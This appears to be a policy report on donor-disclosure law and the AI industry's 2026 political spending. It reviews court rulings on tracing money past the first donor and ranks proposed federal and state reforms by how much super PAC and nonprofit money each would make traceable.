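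The two conservative nonprofits that challenged Arizona's law said they had received death threats over their advocacy and that someone had vandalized a staff member's car. An anonymous donor who joined them cited an attempted firebombing of an anti-abortion group. Their lawyers also pointed to the September 2025 killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as evidence of a "retaliatory environment", the Arizona Capitol Times reported.

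Disclosure can also mislead people about what donors support. Suppose a woman gives $10,000 to a taxpayers' group because she likes its budget research, and the group later buys an ad about abortion. A list of the ad's funders would link her to a message she may dislike. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation v. Meyer* argues that Arizona's law could expose donors who knew nothing about the messages they supposedly supported.

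Disclosure also involves paperwork. Leading the Future can hire election lawyers to handle it, but a small group may have no staff to trace its donors' donors. Alaska also requires donors to file their own reports within 24 hours of giving. According to the Liberty Justice Center's *Smith 9th Cir. Reply*, a brief for the law's challengers, no other state requires this of ordinary donors.

Privacy advocates doubt that voters benefit much from donor disclosure. *No on E v. Chiu* (Sherman, 2024) describes a brief for professors David Primo and Jeffrey Milyo, which argues that laws requiring ads to name donors' donors have no meaningful public benefit. Primo's own experiment supports this claim for voters who are already well informed, but the experiments with attack ads suggest that it is overstated.

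### What "exacting scrutiny" requires

*Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision that struck down limits on independent spending, upheld disclosure requirements. The Court reasoned that disclosure helps voters judge candidates, discourages corruption by exposing large gifts, and helps the government catch people who break contribution limits. It also said that a group could win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would bring threats, harassment or reprisals. In 1982, the Court gave the Socialist Workers Party such an exemption from Ohio's disclosure law.

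In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court freed corporations to spend on elections but also upheld disclosure requirements by a vote of 8–1, with only Justice Thomas disagreeing. The group that sued wanted to advertise its film about Hillary Clinton without reporting its funders, and argued that disclosure should apply only to ads that amount to a call to vote for or against a candidate. The Court rejected that limit because disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and voters have an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election.

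*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the test harder to pass. California required charities to give its attorney general the same list of major donors they gave the IRS. The state said it needed the lists to investigate fraud and would keep them confidential, although it had accidentally posted many of them online. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and investigators rarely used the lists to start a case, so the state was collecting far more names than it needed.

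Courts call this test "exacting scrutiny". The government must have an important reason for demanding the names, and the demand must really serve that reason. Since *Bonta*, it has been clear that the law must also be "narrowly tailored", meaning it can't sweep in many more people than its purpose requires. But the government doesn't have to choose the mildest rule that could work, as it would under the tougher test, strict scrutiny. A dissent in the Tenth Circuit's *Rio Grande Foundation et al. v. Oliver* (2025) repeats Justice Samuel Alito's phrase that the tailoring requirement gives the test "real teeth".

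A state could probably make a group name the large donors whose money paid for an election ad, but it could not demand the group's entire membership list in case some members had helped to pay.

The Supreme Court returned to donor privacy on April 29, 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers for information about its donors. The Court ruled unanimously that the subpoena had already harmed the group, so the group could challenge it in federal court before a state court enforced it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can discourage people from associating even when only officials will see the names, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court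 Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) presents the ruling as a continuation of *Bonta*. Two months later, the Arizona Supreme Court read it more narrowly, as a decision about when a group may sue. The narrower reading seems right, because the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, and the case involved no election law.

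### Rulings on laws that trace money past the first donor

Appeals courts have mostly upheld state and city laws that go further than federal disclosure rules.

| Law | What it requires | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ads name the top three donors, and the top two donors to any of those that is a committee | The Ninth Circuit refused to block it in 2023; the Supreme Court declined the case in October 2024 |
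| Alaska | Donors report the true source of their gifts, and ads carry funding notices | The Ninth Circuit refused to block it in 2024 |
| New Mexico | Groups name large donors behind some ads, including ads that only mention a candidate near an election | The Tenth Circuit upheld it 2–1 in September 2025 |
| Arizona | Groups name original sources of more than $5,000 in campaign media money | The state supreme court rejected a broad challenge 4–3 in June 2026 but let a narrower one continue |
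| Wyoming | Groups name donors whose gifts "relate to" certain election ads | The Tenth Circuit ruled for a gun rights group in 2023 |

The San Francisco case shows that disclosure can reduce speech. A committee called No on E wanted to run ads about a measure on the June 2022 ballot, but it didn't because a major donor would have demanded its money back if the ads had to name it, according to Shapiro and Rosenberger (2024). Graber's opinion in *No on E v. David Chiu* (2023) nonetheless let the city's disclosure law stand. Nine Ninth Circuit judges objected when the full court refused to rehear the case, according to Law360's *No on E v. David Chiu*. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, which left the law in place, as the Campaign Legal Center's *Denial of Certiorari* explains. Declining to hear a case doesn't mean the justices agreed with the law.

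In the Ninth Circuit's *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), Alaska defended requiring reports from donors by arguing that only the donor knows where the money came from. The judges agreed and considered the form easy to complete, particularly for people giving their own money, Courthouse News reported. Requiring the form from those people is still odd, because they have no earlier source to trace.

The New Mexico case matters for AI advertising. The Rio Grande Foundation wanted to mail a scorecard grading state legislators, without asking anyone to vote for or against them. The law would have made it name donors to its general fund, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico Political Donor Disclosure Law is Constitutional* (2025) reports that the Tenth Circuit found the law served voters' interest in knowing who the large donors were and was narrow enough to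 be constitutional.

In April 2026, the Rio Grande Foundation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Court's docket for *Rio Grande Foundation v. Maggie Toulouse Oliver* (2026). Its *Rio Grande Cert Reply Brief* (2026) describes a "gray area" between pure issue advocacy and election ads. An October ad asking viewers to call Representative Doe about a national AI law would fall into it. *Citizens United* seems to favor New Mexico, since it upheld disclosure for ads that merely mentioned a candidate. But the foundation can reply that the federal rule, as the FEC applies it, doesn't reach donors who gave for general support.

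A ruling for the foundation could limit future laws aimed at ads like these. It would protect donors much less when the ads they fund openly support or oppose a candidate, as most of the AI super PACs' ads did.

### The features that help a law survive

High thresholds, a clear link to election spending and notice to donors have helped disclosure laws in court. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on all three, citing the law's minimum amounts, its focus on campaign media and donors' right to opt out. Wyoming's law ran into problems without such limits. The gun rights group kept all its donations in one fund, so nobody could tell which ones "related to" its ads, and naming every donor would have identified people who didn't support its election messages.

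The Arizona challengers gave the example of someone who donates to a church, which then passes the money to a group that buys campaign ads. The majority answered that the law can't expose a donor who never had the chance to opt out. This protects unwitting donors, but it may also make the money harder to trace, because the law doesn't say who must notify donors further up the chain. If nobody does, disclosure could stop at the intermediary. The court left that problem to the state's election commission and later lawsuits.

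All seven justices agreed that the two nonprofits and two anonymous donors could try to show that the law was unconstitutional as applied to them. Their evidence so far has gaps, since the nonprofits described threats against themselves and their staff, not against donors, and their affiliated PACs had already named donors without apparent trouble. Still, the majority said it would be unreasonable to demand proof of past harassment from donors whose names had never been public. *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*, by the challengers' lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, and the Campaign Legal Center's *In a Victory for Voters, Arizona Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 211* both present the decision as a win.

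The decision doesn't settle what the First Amendment allows, because the challengers relied only on Arizona's constitution and the court applied its own test. A separate federal challenge, *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer*, does raise the First Amendment. A federal district judge in Arizona dismissed it in 2024 with limited permission to amend, and the challengers appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court's rulings on San Francisco's and Alaska's disclosure rules should help Arizona in the appeal.

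### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI wanted information about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

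OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He noted that Encode, one of the groups, had sided with Musk early in the dispute. According to *The Influence Machine*, OpenAI called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". If Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had been secretly paying OpenAI's critics, that could plausibly have mattered to the case.

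The groups called the requests intimidation. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. He conceded that OpenAI might have had a good-faith argument if it had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. But OpenAI also demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety bill. The Decoder reported that the Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, according to Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

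Johnston also investigates who pays for pro-industry posts, so he can hardly object to every question about funders. The better objection is that this request is too broad. Asking whether Musk paid a group fits OpenAI's stated purpose much more closely than asking for everything the group has written about a bill. Although a private company issued these subpoenas, a court would have to enforce them, so the recipients could raise First Amendment objections, much as First Choice did against New Jersey.

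The episode supports the argument that powerful organizations can use questions about funding to pressure small ones. It is weaker evidence against election disclosure laws, which apply to groups on every side and can set a minimum size. A group that buys no campaign ads would not have to disclose anything under Arizona's law, but it can still receive a subpoena.

### Naming large donors without exposing small ones

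Under current federal law, a super PAC must name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, but Public First Action can keep a $10 million donor's name private.

A much higher disclosure threshold would lose little information about the main AI donors. All six outside donors to Leading the Future and its affiliates gave at least $100,000, so a rule that named only donors of $100,000 or more would still identify all six. It would not name an Adobe employee who gave $1,000 to Defending Our Values. Arizona's $5,000 threshold would also have kept the California theater director's name private.

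A disclosure threshold can't protect every donor who faces danger. The anonymous plaintiffs in Arizona each gave more than $5,000, and a rich supporter of a hated cause may need privacy as much as a poor one. *Buckley*'s exemption exists for such cases, and Arizona separately withholds names when disclosure would create a serious risk of physical harm. But donors have to seek this protection before their names become public, which takes time and usually a lawyer.

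Large companies would probably find it harder to qualify, since personal threats, such as death threats at home, can target their executives but not the companies themselves. Their best argument may be fear of reprisals by government officials, because AI companies depend on them for contracts and export licenses. *Buckley* covers reprisals by officials as well as by private citizens, but a company would need evidence that such reprisals were reasonably likely.

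## Reforms and which gaps they would close

Court rulings on donor privacy leave Congress room to require the names of large donors who pay for election ads, and members have introduced several bills to do so. None had become law by early December 2026. They all expire when the current Congress ends in January and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

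### The DISCLOSE Act

The *Democracy Is Strengthened by Casting Light On Spending in Elections Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or DISCLOSE Act, is the main proposal for tracing money that passes through nonprofits. All 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 139 House Democrats sponsored it in March, according to *Whitehouse, Pappas, and Colleagues Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act to End Corrupting Influence* (Office of Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse, 2026). It has no Republican sponsors, and Senate Republicans blocked earlier versions in 2012 and twice in 2022.

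The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give a group that spends more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in a two-year election cycle 24 hours to name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more. The group would have to file again each time it spent another $10,000. The rule would cover super PACs, companies, unions and most nonprofits, but not 501(c)(3) charities.

A gift to another group counts as campaign spending if the giver has reason to know that the recipient will spend $50,000 or more on campaigns within two years. A nonprofit therefore couldn't escape the rule by letting a super PAC buy the ads. Public First Action, which gave $24.3 million to its own super PACs, would have had to name its large donors before New York's June primary. Anthropic could have stayed off the list if it had put its ban on election spending in writing and the nonprofit had kept Anthropic's gifts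 in a separate account.

The bill would also make private companies list the people who own or control them. Lonsdale Enterprises, which gave $250,000 to American Mission, would have had to disclose whether Joe Lonsdale controls it. Tamarack Aspen would have had one day to name the donors behind its first large gift to Kentucky 4th PAC.

Groups could legally avoid much of this disclosure. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office, explains that an organization may set up a separate fund for election spending and name only the donors to that fund. If Build American AI gave $3 million from its general account to its super PAC, Building the Future, it would have to name every donor of $10,000 or more who hadn't restricted their gift, including those who meant to pay for data center ads. If the $3 million came instead from a separate fund with a single donor, the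 group would have to name only that donor.

A donor could also use a trust, which is not on the bill's list of covered organizations. The super PAC would name the trust, which wouldn't have to name anyone. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticizes the FEC for letting very wealthy donors hide their support for candidates behind living trusts.

The bill has a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. Its disclosure threshold is twice Arizona's, it lets donors keep their money out of campaigns, and it exempts people who can show that disclosure would bring serious threats, harassment or reprisals. Criticism and "social ostracism" don't count, so Greg Brockman couldn't have claimed the exemption on the grounds that his colleagues were angry.

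Unlike Arizona's law, the DISCLOSE Act doesn't require groups to warn donors before spending their money on campaign ads. It could require disclosing the name of someone who gave to Public First Action for policy research and never heard about the transfers. The bill also covers ads that attack a candidate without urging a vote, so it would face the objection that the Rio Grande Foundation has raised against New Mexico's law. Adding a warning to donors would probably help the bill more in court than raising its disclosure threshold.

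### Donors' names on the ads

The DISCLOSE Act would require most video ads from outside groups to show the sponsor's five largest funders of the past year, with the amounts, for at least six seconds. A narrower bill from September, the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act, would require ads to show the top three donors of $5,000 or more, according to *Kaptur, Mullin Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act to Empower Voters* (2026), from Rep. Marcy Kaptur's office.

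Both bills share a weakness, which is that they cover only donors who gave directly to an ad's sponsor. Under either bill, Think Big's ads against Alex Bores would have named Leading the Future and Ron Conway. Conway would have been the only person named, although he supplied about 2 percent of Think Big's money. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, who supplied nearly all the rest through Leading the Future, would not have appeared.

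Arizona avoids this problem by requiring ads to name their original donors, and Congress could adopt the same rule. The legal risk seems modest, since San Francisco's similar requirement is still in force.

### Donor reports before election day

Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* counted 65 pop-up super PACs in the 2026 elections. They spent about $80 million before they had to name their donors.

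In May, Representatives Jason Crow and Chris Deluzio, both Democrats, introduced the *Stopping Hidden Interests and Non-disclosure in Elections Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or SHINE Act. It would require a committee to report within 48 hours any contribution of $1,000 or more that it receives fewer than 20 days before an election in which it spends money. According to HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass quickly but could become part of a larger package.

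The SHINE Act would have worked well against Lead Left PAC, which received its first $2.69 million on May 5 and 6. Nebraska Democrats could have learned by May 8, four days before their primary, that the money came from Conservative Americans PAC.

The bill would be easy to get around, though. A monthly filer in Kentucky could have raised all its money in April, before the bill's 20-day period began, and still not disclosed its donors until after the vote.

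Leading the Future's structure would also make the bill less effective. The bill's official title describes committees that spend on candidates or parties, but Leading the Future gives money to affiliates that buy the ads. If a donor gave Leading the Future $10 million in late October, its affiliate Think Big would report a transfer from Leading the Future, and the donor's name would become public after the election.

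For Building the Future, the result would depend on when the money arrived. A gift after October 14 would have become public before the November vote, but one in early October could have stayed private until December 3 if the group waited to spend it. A better rule would require a committee to list its recent donors, along with the donors of any super PAC that funds the committee, whenever it files a 24- or 48-hour notice about an ad.

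Such a law would probably survive a court challenge, since candidates already report large late contributions within 48 hours and the bill would change only the deadline for super PACs to disclose names they must already disclose.

### The petition on sub-vendors

In June 2021, the Campaign Legal Center and a technology policy center at Duke University asked the FEC to require reports of payments that vendors make on a committee's behalf. The proposed rule would cover political committees and other groups that report election ads, according to the FEC's *Comments sought on petition to require disclosure of ultimate payees* (2021). The FEC has not adopted it.

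Such a rule would have required Think Big and American Mission to list the pollsters, texting companies and ad buyers behind more than $30 million in payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge. The DISCLOSE Act would not close this gap, because it requires a group to name only the company it pays directly.

The petitioners also cited Kanye West's 2020 presidential campaign, which reported paying $2.7 million to Millennial Strategies, a firm with Democratic roots. In a letter to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2022) relayed a Daily Beast report, based on anonymous sources, that much of the money went to Mercury Public Affairs for its work. The center described Mercury as a major Republican firm. If the sources were right, omitting Mercury's name concealed which party's consultants were running the campaign.

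The Institute for Free Speech (2021) opposed the petition. It pointed out that the law requires committees to report spending "by the reporting committee", which may not include a vendor's payment to its own supplier, and said the proposal could reach salaries, rent and utility bills. California has a narrower sub-vendor rule, but the institute said spenders there often don't get sub-vendors' names in time for 24-hour reports and have to file corrections.

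These are good reasons to narrow the rule. The FEC could require committees to name only the outside firms that receive more than a set amount for ads, polling, mail or texting, and let them do so in their regular reports instead of the rapid notices. A committee might then avoid this by using a vendor that hired the pollster's staff directly, but arranging that for every supplier would be expensive and hard to hide.

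Legal authority is a harder question. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a challenger would have a real chance of defeating the rule. Congress could remove that doubt with one sentence of legislation.

The 2021 petition is now more than five years old, and the petitioners might be able to force a decision by suing. In January, a federal judge ruled in a case about an unrelated 2019 petition that the FEC's delay was unreasonable and told the parties to propose a schedule, according to FEC (2026). Even if a lawsuit made the FEC decide, the agency could still reject the 2021 petition.

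### Online ads and paid posts

The Honest Ads Act would apply television's disclosure rules to paid online ads and make large platforms keep public records of political ads. It has had more bipartisan support than the DISCLOSE Act. Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner and Republican Lindsey Graham introduced it in the Senate (U.S. Congress, 2023). It did not pass there, although Petry notes that the House has approved both bills more than once.

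If a nonprofit ran an online ad in October asking people to call Representative Doe about an AI law, it would have to report the cost to the FEC. But it could probably still leave out donors who gave for general support, as television advertisers do.

According to Modern Action, a site that summarizes legislation, the required records would also cover issue ads from buyers who spend more than $500 a year. Build American AI's ads for a national AI law would qualify. But Google and Meta already publish such records, so the main benefit would be to prevent them from stopping.

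The platform requirement has some legal risk. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from enforcing a similar law against news sites. A federal law limited to the largest advertising platforms would be easier to defend.

The 2026 version of the DISCLOSE Act would also cover influencers paid to support or attack a candidate. It would have applied to a paid video against Bores, but not to the $5,000 videos about China that Build American AI sponsored, because their scripts named no candidate. For the same reason, it would not cover most of the posts on X about chip exports.

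A law requiring labels on all paid posts about public policy would cover those videos. It would also be the easiest of these proposals to challenge under the First Amendment, because it would regulate speech with no connection to an election.

California already requires a label on paid political promotion. Petry reports that Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor, paid one influencer $100,000, and that the race brought accusations of missing labels. In August, Austin (2026) reported in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* that the state might start fining creators. Fines seem sensible, since influencers risk little by leaving off a label if nobody checks or issues fines.

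### Lobbying reports with positions and contacts

Congress could change the quarterly lobbying form in three ways. It could make companies state their position on each bill, as Colorado does. It could make them name the officials they contacted, as agents of foreign governments already must. It could also make them report what they spend on grassroots lobbying, meaning campaigns that urge the public to contact lawmakers.

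The simplest change is to require companies to state on the form what amendment they want, so they can't hide their aims by saying only that they want to "amend" a bill.

A list of contacts would show which senators a company's lobbyists met before a vote. It would omit senators' meetings with executives who don't qualify as lobbyists, unless the company had to report those too. Legislators may also dislike publishing their own calendars, and their opposition could be a bigger obstacle than constitutional limits.

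Grassroots lobbying reports would matter most for Build American AI, which offered a template letter asking legislators to remove regulations. If the law required the group to report only its costs, the reports would show how much it spent but not who supplied the money. Requiring it to name large funders as well could expose many of the donors behind its $50 million in reserves. The group could then avoid reporting by dropping the request to contact Congress and running the same ads as general education.

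In 2007, the Senate voted to remove a requirement to disclose paid grassroots lobbying from an ethics bill. The courts would probably accept a requirement to report costs more readily than one to name donors. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law after interpreting it to cover mainly direct contact with Congress.

### Disclosure to investors

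The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could require publicly traded companies to report their political gifts, including gifts to nonprofits. A group of law professors asked for such a rule in 2011. From late 2015, Congress repeatedly used spending laws to stop the SEC from finishing one.

An SEC rule would apply to a company's contributions rather than to the ads they fund. If Microsoft or Nvidia had given to Build American AI, for example, the company would have to report the gift even if the nonprofit spent it on ads that named no candidate. Nobody has shown that either company gave to the group. None of the election law proposals discussed here would cover such a gift as directly.

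However, the rule wouldn't have covered Andreessen Horowitz or the Brockmans, because it would apply only to publicly traded companies. It would become more useful if OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public, which Campaign Legal Center says both are moving toward. A company could still avoid it by leaving political giving to its executives. It could also pay dues to a trade association that then funded the nonprofit, so a good rule would cover dues as well.

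Shareholders can propose the same disclosure at a single company without waiting for the SEC, but votes on such proposals are usually advisory. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a proposal has no real chance of passing without his support.

A company might challenge an SEC rule as forced speech or argue that a $10 million gift is too small to matter to investors. The second argument has some force for a company worth trillions of dollars, but investors may care more about the reputational damage than about the money.

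### A five-member FEC

These rules would have little effect if the FEC couldn't enforce them. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021, would have cut the commission from six members to five, with no more than two from one party. It would also have let the agency's top lawyer start an investigation unless a majority of commissioners objected. The bill failed in the Senate.

Giving staff this power would probably matter more than having an odd number of commissioners. Under the bill, the commissioners' tie in the Trump vendor case would have let an investigation proceed. If the staff recommended investigating Think Big and American Mission, two commissioners out of four could no longer block the investigation.

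A serious drawback of a five-member commission is that the nominally independent fifth member could be loyal to the president, which might give one party the three votes it needed to punish its opponents.

The Campaign Legal Center's 2025 report recommends that a nonpartisan panel of campaign finance experts suggest nominees to the Federal Election Commission. This could produce better commissioners, but a president could ignore the suggestions. Letting staff lead investigations while keeping the commission's even party split would be a safer change, because staff could gather evidence but any penalty would still need support from both parties.

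### Other bills, and what the groups could do themselves

The AI Ads Act would ban deceptive AI-made ads that misrepresent candidates, according to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Generated* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office. It would not require disclosure of any donations from the AI industry.

A bill from October could affect AI executives more directly. It would stop billionaires and corporate executives from donating to federal campaigns while they benefit from government contracts, according to *Van Hollen, Garcia Announce New Bill to Prevent Billionaires, Corporate Execs from* (2026), from Sen. Chris Van Hollen's office. If it covers gifts to super PACs, executives at AI companies with federal contracts might have to stop giving. Because the bill restricts gifts rather than just requiring their disclosure, it would face a much harder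 constitutional test.

Republicans have proposed different disclosure rules. *Steil Introduces Comprehensive Campaign Finance Reforms*, from Rep. Steil's office, lists tighter checks on credit card donations, a ban on helping someone give in another person's name, and an end to the minimum amount for reporting donors. The ban could help in a case like Tamarack Aspen's if investigators found a straw donor. But the package would require a super PAC to name someone who gave it $20 while letting Public First Action leave a $10 million donor unnamed, which seems backward if the aim is to show voters who has influence.

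The groups could disclose more without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and Meta already announce some of their political giving. Public First Action and Build American AI could ask their large donors for permission to name them. Leading the Future could name the firms that work under Lantern and Summit Ridge. Anthropic could also make its next gift to Public First Action conditional on the group naming its other large donors.

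Voluntary disclosure is quick and raises no constitutional problem. However, groups can choose what to reveal and stop when disclosure becomes embarrassing, and the public can't easily check whether the information is complete.

### Spending limits or better enforcement

The Campaign Legal Center supports most of these disclosure proposals but doesn't think disclosure is enough. In its September study of AI money, it argues that "a more fundamental change is needed" and calls for an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. The Leading the Future network's spending supports this view. Voters could look up the source of nearly all the money behind its super PACs, but the network still spent $8.2 million against one congressional candidate.

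Disclosure can't reduce the influence of someone willing to give $25 million under their own name. A general limit on independent spending could, but it would require either a Supreme Court reversal of *Buckley* or a constitutional amendment. A Montana ballot proposal that Petry describes was meant to eliminate corporate political spending, but it would leave individuals such as the Brockmans free to give. Limits could also push more money into issue ads by groups like Build American AI, where disclosure is weakest, so limits and disclosure would work better together than separately.

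Others think the FEC mainly needs to apply its existing rules. The Institute for Free Speech argued that clearer descriptions of what payments were for would help more than listing sub-vendors. The Campaign Legal Center itself says current law already bans the shell vendor payments it has complained about.

Enforcement could do a good deal to improve disclosure of spending. The FEC might reveal who worked under Lantern and Summit Ridge, and it could penalize groups that file late. But Public First Action's gifts to its super PACs and Build American AI's ads appear to be legal, so even a perfectly functioning FEC would probably leave nearly all of the $81 million to $124 million from unnamed donors untraceable.

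Issue One prepared a statement, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, for the Senate's December 7 vote on the FEC nominees. In it, Michael Beckel, who directs the group's work on money in politics, wants the agency to clear its backlog of more than 300 cases, but says the rules themselves are "full of holes".

### Ranking the reforms

The list below ranks reforms by how reliably they would have made large sums of AI money traceable in 2026. The amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once.

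| Rank | Reform | Gap it would close | AI money made traceable | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DISCLOSE Act | Nonprofits that fund super PACs | $24.3 million to $124 million, back to donors | Congress |
| 2 | Sub-vendor reporting | Shell vendors | More than $30 million, forward to the firms that did the work | FEC, or Congress with less legal risk |
| 3 | Grassroots lobbying reports that name funders | Issue ads and influencer campaigns that name no candidate | Up to $41 million to $64 million, back to donors | Congress |
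| 4 | SEC rule on political gifts | Public companies' gifts to nonprofits | Unknown | SEC, if Congress allows it |
| 5 | Donor reports before the vote | Pop-up super PACs | About $2.5 million, a month earlier | Congress |
| 6 | Honest Ads Act | Online ads outside FEC reports | Some ad costs, but few donors | Congress |
| 7 | Lobbying positions and contacts | Companies' unstated aims | None | Congress |
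| Not ranked | Redesigned FEC | Deadlocks over enforcement | Depends on the rules it enforces | Congress |

The DISCLOSE Act ranks first among these reforms even if the groups adapt to it. The low figure assumes that Public First Action used a separate election fund and named only the donors behind the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs. The high figure assumes that both nonprofits paid for election work from their general accounts and that nearly all their donors gave at least $10,000 without restrictions. Well-advised groups would use separate funds, so the actual figure would probably be much closer to $24 million.

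Sub-vendor reporting ranks above grassroots disclosure because its result is more certain. The super PACs have already reported their payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge, and a rule would only have to require reporting of what those firms then paid to sub-vendors. But it would reveal no new donors, so it would rank near the bottom for a reader who cares only about who gave the money.

Grassroots disclosure could expose more hidden donors than any other reform except the DISCLOSE Act, but no major bill contains the version needed, and the courts might reject it. The SEC rule could rank higher or lower depending on who funded Build American AI. It would be very effective if the donors were mostly public companies, but would reveal none of them if they were individual investors.

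Requiring disclosure of lobbying positions ranks last among these reforms only because it would not trace any money. The positions would be easy to report, and the public would learn more from them about what Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia want than from any donor list.

The FEC could adopt a sub-vendor rule without Congress. It could also clarify that ad notices don't excuse a committee from filing a pre-election report, which would settle the dispute over Kentucky 4th PAC. The Campaign Legal Center says current rules let campaigns pay to promote online content without "paid for by" notices, and a new rule could require those notices. The FEC could also make nonprofits that buy their own election ads name more donors, as the D.C. Circuit's 2020 decision seems to require. The FEC needs four votes to adopt rules, as it does for enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

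States can adopt Arizona's tracing rule and California's funding labels for their own elections, but federal law overrides state disclosure rules for congressional races. Delaware could also require companies such as Lantern and Summit Ridge to name their owners publicly. That would show whether the people who run the super PACs also own the companies the PACs pay, and it would not require any action by the FEC.
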